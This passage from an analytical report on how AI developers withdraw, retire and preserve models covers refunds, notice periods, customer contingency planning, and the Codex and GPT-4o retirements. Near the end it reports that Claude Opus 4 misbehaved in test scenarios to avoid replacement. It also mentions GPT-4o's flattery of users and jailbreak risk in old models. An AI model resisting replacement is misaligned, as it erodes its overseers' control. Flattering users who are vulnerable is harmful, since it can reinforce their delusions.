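Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its offer to partial refunds for subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 and who cancelled by June 20. They had to decide whether to cancel before anyone knew when Fable 5 would return. According to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, some American users had cancelled in time but not yet received any money. Users in the EU had more success because European law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases.

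An automatic credit would be fairer than making people cancel. Someone who had moved from a $20 plan to a $100 one to use Fable 5 would get back about $51 for 19 days, and could keep the subscription. After the model returned, Anthropic did give subscribers five more days of Fable 5 in their plans, moving the end date from July 7 to July 12, though Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) attributes the extension to complaints about the earlier date.

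The developer should publish the conditions for restoring the model when it withdraws it, or within a day or two. These should state what test the model has to pass, who will run it, who will decide whether to restore the model, and when they will next review the evidence. The conditions should also be achievable. For example, the developer could require three outside teams to each spend 100 hours on variations of the bypass without exposing new skills, rather than require that nobody can bypass the safeguards. If a government ordered the withdrawal, the developer should ask it for such conditions in writing on the first day.

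Developers can restore access more safely in stages, starting with known users and watching for misuse before each expansion. Anthropic followed this order, restoring access to approved American organisations first and to the public five days later. Each stage should have a date, because a temporary restriction can otherwise become permanent for the users due to regain access last. Anthropic's foreign Mythos partners still had no date for regaining access when Fable 5 came back.

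### What customers can prepare

A customer first has to know where it uses a model, including inside automated agents and other suppliers' products. In June, Greenberg Traurig also suggested keeping a record of when access stopped and which substitute replaced the model. The record would help a customer claim a refund, or help a bank show a regulator how it kept its service running.

The easiest substitute is an older model from the same developer, since the contract, the login and most of the code stay the same. This worked for Notion. An older model fails as a substitute if the developer has wider trouble, as on June 23, when errors affected several of the remaining Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). A second supplier protects against one developer's outages, but less against government restrictions, since the US asked OpenAI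 to limit GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still off. For work that must never stop, a customer can keep an open-weight model on its own machines and accept lower quality during an emergency.

Programmers can also choose between a *pinned version*, a name that always refers to the same release, and a general name that moves to the newest release automatically. Pinning prevents surprise changes, and would have kept a customer from adopting Fable 5 on its first day by accident. But a program pinned to a withdrawn model stops working unless it has a second name to try. Programmers do best to pin the version, list one or two substitutes in order, and keep the names in a settings file, where staff can change them without editing the program.

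Pinning a model also does not prevent changes to its safeguards. Fable 5 came back under the same name with a stricter classifier, so customers should repeat their tests on a restored model before moving work back to it.

An untested plan may fail for a trivial reason, such as an expired password or a low spending limit at the second supplier. A company can test the plan by sending 5% of its traffic to the substitute for a day, and by switching off the main model for an hour at a quiet time. It should also compare the two models' answers on a saved set of real tasks.

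How much preparation is worthwhile depends on what an interruption would cost. Suppose a product earns $20,000 a day, and an unprepared team would need five days to switch models. If there is a 10% chance of a sudden withdrawal each year, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Preparation that cuts the delay to an hour saves nearly all of that, so spending $5,000 a year on a tested second supplier is sensible. A team that would lose only $500 a day has an expected loss of $250 a year, and can reasonably just note the name of another model.

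## Retiring a model on a schedule

Most hosted models go out of service through *retirement*, a planned end that the developer announces in advance. Anthropic retired eight models this way between January and November 2026. Unlike a withdrawal for danger, a retirement gives customers time to switch before the final day and avoid going without a working model. They still have to do the work of switching, and they lose anything the old model did better.

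### Why developers retire models

Developers retire models on a schedule mainly because computing capacity is limited. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in line with the number of models served. Google tried a partial measure in September 2026, closing its Gemini 2.5 models to new users but continuing to serve existing users, so that old and new applications would both have enough capacity.

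A developer also has to maintain the safeguards on every model it keeps. The probes that screen Fable 5.1's traffic use that model's internal activations, so the developer would probably have to train and test a separate probe for each model. If it stopped updating an old model's safeguards, attackers' newer techniques would gradually defeat them.

An old model may also have a known fault that its successor lacks, such as GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users. A mild fault is a good reason to schedule the model's retirement. If the fault is serious, the developer should withdraw or repair the model straight away, because months of notice would leave users exposed to it.

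### Notice periods

OpenAI sets minimum notice periods for its API by type of model, and can shorten them for safety or legal reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic sets one minimum period for all public models. In *Gemini deprecations*, Google lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises "advance notice" of the exact date, but doesn't specify how much.

| Service | Notice promised | Recent example | After the final day |
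|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, general models | 6 months | GPT-5: six months, to December 11, 2026 | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |
| OpenAI API, specialised and image models | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: six months, to April 1, 2027 | The same |
| OpenAI API, previews | Possibly only 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: about three months, to February 1, 2027 | The same |
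| ChatGPT | No fixed period | GPT-4o: 15 days, to February 13, 2026 | Conversations continue on a newer model |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, to January 22, 2027 | Requests fail |
| Gemini API | No fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, to December 1, 2026 | Google often sends requests to a newer model |

OpenAI has not always kept to its minimum notice period. On October 14, 2026, it gave API customers three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Neither resembles the policy's examples of specialised variants, so both should apparently have had six months.

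Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. Its announcements in January and June 2025 gave about six months, whereas all five in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. The company also publishes the earliest date each model could be retired, usually a year after release. A model can stay in service past that date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has since October 2026.

Google's retirements are the hardest to plan around. On September 18, 2026, Google said it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. On November 2, it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash would end on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on October 13 and will end service on December 15, nine weeks later, with two weeks' notice to customers.

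Suppose a company needs ten weeks to test a new model in software that handles medical records. With six months' notice, it finishes more than three months before the old model is retired. With Anthropic's 60 days, it finishes ten days after the retirement, and with the 29 days Google gave, it finishes almost six weeks after.

Google partly makes up for short notice by sending requests for a retired model to its replacement. This prevents many outages, since most of the moves in Kim's study came after the old model had shut down. But the customer then depends on a model it may never have tested, and a scientist repeating a measurement is better off with an error message than with an answer from a different model. Argon's replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the same prices and request format but can reason more before answering, which raises bills and slows responses. Requests for Gemini 2.5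 Pro now go to a model with an incompatible format for some functions, so some software may fail anyway.

Customers who buy access through a cloud company may have different retirement dates. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service have their own schedules. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model a month before retiring it, so new users can't start building products on it in its last weeks.

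### Apps and programming interfaces

A developer can also retire a model from an app and from the API at different times. In early June 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex, its coding agent, for people who signed in with a ChatGPT account. Both stayed in the API, where GPT-5.3-Codex will run until April 2027. GitHub guarantees business customers of its coding assistant access to GPT-5.3-Codex for 12 months from the model's launch, to give them time for their own security and safety reviews (*GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026).

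Many subscribers learned of the change when the model disappeared from their menu. In a thread about the removal on OpenAI's forum, one user said their allowance had lasted all day with the older model but ran out in under two hours with the newer ones. Another user, whose company had a business plan covering many people, threatened to switch providers. A forum moderator agreed that OpenAI should have communicated the change better and earlier.

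These complaints identify a loss that test scores don't measure, which is that subscribers get less work from a fixed allowance, though they don't show how many subscribers preferred the old model. The API was a poor substitute because it charges for each use. Some users also doubted that OpenAI wanted a simpler set of models, since it was still running these two. OpenAI could reply that it needs fewer chips for a model when only API customers use it, but it gets that saving by taking the model away from subscribers.

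The next change went better. On July 31, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT accounts would lose access to GPT-5.4 in Codex on August 31, and listed the saved settings and scheduled tasks that users should update before then.

Shorter notice in apps makes sense for casual users, who can pick another model from a menu in seconds. It works less well for people who have built a custom assistant or a daily routine around one model. A developer could identify these people from its records and give them the same notice as API customers.

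### The original Codex in 2023

OpenAI first used the name Codex for a programming model from 2021. It was a free trial version with tight usage limits, but researchers used it widely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the shutdown notice to March 20, 2023, and the shutdown to three days later.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers since August 2021 that named Codex in their abstracts. It called this a likely undercount because the search missed papers published elsewhere and drafts in progress, although the search may also have caught papers that only mentioned the model. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. But even a better model can't replace the retired one for research, because if it gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

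OpenAI's spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, answered that Codex had been a free, limited trial from the start (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, 2023). That is a reasonable defence against a claim for compensation, but it does not explain why the company couldn't wait a few months. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision a strategic misstep because it weakened programmers' trust in OpenAI just as competition was growing.

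After the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Applicants had to fill out a form, and AI Snake Oil criticised OpenAI for not explaining who qualified, how long approval would take or when access would end.

The main Codex model was still in service more than two months after its supposed shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault in it on June 2. OpenAI later listed a second shutdown date, January 4, 2024. If it kept to that date, researchers had about nine extra months, which was enough to finish most studies already under way, but they could not use the model to check a Codex paper in 2025.

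### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, without giving users time to compare the two. After protests, it restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Altman promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

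On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users only 15 days' notice. Organisations on business, enterprise and education plans had 64 days, until April 3, to keep using the model in customised versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage understates demand because only paying users could choose the model. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, and one user in 20 paid, about 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o on a given day. The figure also leaves out people who used it once or twice a week.

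Several studies have looked at why people objected:

- *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main reasons. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and many saw it as a companion. The loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about fairness and autonomy.
- *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by subject. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and another 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.
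- *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user reported crying all morning, while other people complained about weaker reasoning or uneven performance.

These studies draw on people who chose to post, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of how common such feelings were. They also suggest that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger in August 2025 by leaving both models in the menu for a few months.

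It is less clear what the successors lacked. Many users said OpenAI's newer models were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared model generations using clinical criteria, disputes that explanation. It suggests that the protest was a form of grief and not a rational judgment about lost ability. That doesn't seem true of everyone, since some people had built their work around the model, but grief is a real harm to users in any case.

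How users respond to the loss also depends on how they explain it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users often think of a companion as separate from the technology that runs it. Some therefore believed that their companion was intact but constrained by the company. Faced with similar changes, some users looked for technical fixes, while others mourned or moved on.

Users' attachment to a model can also be an argument for retiring it. Terre, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, argued that GPT-4o was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it showed how strongly it had shaped its users' behaviour. The argument has some merit, since a model that flatters people will be popular with some of those it harms. But popularity alone does not show that a model is harmful. If it did, a developer could dismiss every complaint about a retirement. OpenAI's announcement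 did not cite danger as a reason, and the company left versions of GPT-4o in the API for another 11 months.

API access helped users attached to the ChatGPT version less than it might seem, because OpenAI removed that version's API counterpart, *chatgpt-4o-latest*, on February 17, four days after the change in the app. The versions that remained in the API dated from 2024.

### Making the change easier

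Keeping the old model available alongside its successor reduces customers' losses the most, because they can compare the two on their own work. OpenAI advises API customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. The overlap should start when the successor is ready for general use, because a preview that may disappear within weeks is a poor basis for this comparison.

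Pinned versions also help during these tests, and GitHub's 12-month guarantee adds a known end date. Smaller customers could benefit from a similar guarantee, which a developer could make affordable by offering it for one model a year.

Customers also have to notice the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model that is due to be retired. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models they use. Since so many programmers still move late, a developer could switch the model off for ten minutes one month before the final day. Anyone who had missed the emails would then find out in time to act.

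Customers who have retrained a model on their own data have a harder problem, because OpenAI retires these versions along with the original. It is also closing its self-service retraining, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. A customer with a retrained GPT-4.1 will lose it eight days later and may have no simple way to build an equivalent. Applications built on retrained models already needed by far the most new code in Kim's sample. OpenAI announced the end of retraining in May 2026 but the end of GPT-4.1 only in October, so customers had only 12 weeks in which they knew about both.

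### What Anthropic preserves

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily internally. Before retiring a model, the company interviews it about its development and use, records any preferences it expresses about future models, and keeps the record with the weights.

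Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model's character, and researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones. There is also a safety risk, because Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced when it had no other option. The company hopes that retiring models more gently will make such behaviour less likely. The last and most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

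In the first interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were largely neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who valued particular models. In response, Anthropic adopted a standard process and published advice for those users, now titled *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app, and others can apply for API access, which the company said it would grant liberally. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, following the model's request for a way to share its reflections.

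Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. It has retired seven more since then, and in its list of retirements it describes no similar access to them, saying only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point". Continued access therefore depends on which models Anthropic considers special. Researchers need some less interesting models too, because published studies may have used them.

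Preserving a model's weights costs little and makes it possible to run the model again later, but users don't benefit until someone does. The model's answers also depended on standing instructions, filters and other software around it, so Anthropic would need to store those too for a scientist to reproduce an old result exactly. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company, so an archive held by an independent body would be safer.

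### Whether to keep every model available

The argument for keeping every model available is that users know best which one suits them and researchers need access to old ones. The argument against it is cost. Suppose an old model costs $300,000 a week to run, including chips, staff and safeguards. If 100,000 people prefer it to its replacement, keeping it is worthwhile when they value the difference at more than $3 a week each, on average. That is plausible for a popular model like GPT-4o, and a developer could find out by charging for access. If only 2,000 people prefer the old model, they would have to value the difference at more than $150 a week each, and few individuals would pay that much.

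A developer could support research on retired models by loading each one for one week every quarter and letting approved scientists run their experiments then. This would use about 8% of the computing time of continuous service. Some setup costs would recur each quarter, so the saving would be somewhat smaller than that figure suggests.

Old models can also add risk, because an attacker can pick whichever is easiest to jailbreak. If a developer kept ten old models, and each had an independent 5% chance that someone would find a universal jailbreak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The harm this could cause depends on what the models can do. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only about half a year in cybersecurity, so a two-year-old model probably gives a hacker little that open-weight models don't. A recent model with unusual hacking skills could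 add more risk.

The release of newer models doesn't reduce the harm an older model does to its own users. A model that encourages delusions, for example, can harm a vulnerable person without any attacker being involved. For a model like GPT-4o, this harm is a stronger reason to end general access than weak protection against hackers. It doesn't justify ending research access, because scientists who study flattery need models that show this behavior.

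Retiring old models too quickly can weaken safety as well. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic has to keep that model, or another suitable fallback, available for as long as Fable 5 is in service.

A developer could instead publish a retired model's weights, so that anyone who still wants the model can pay to run it. AI Snake Oil recommended open models for research in 2023 for much the same reason. Publication would suit an old model with no unusual dangerous capabilities, and the weights would remain available even if the company closed. But the developer could not undo this, and anyone could remove the safeguards. If a model's main fault is that it harms vulnerable users, supervised research access is the better choice.
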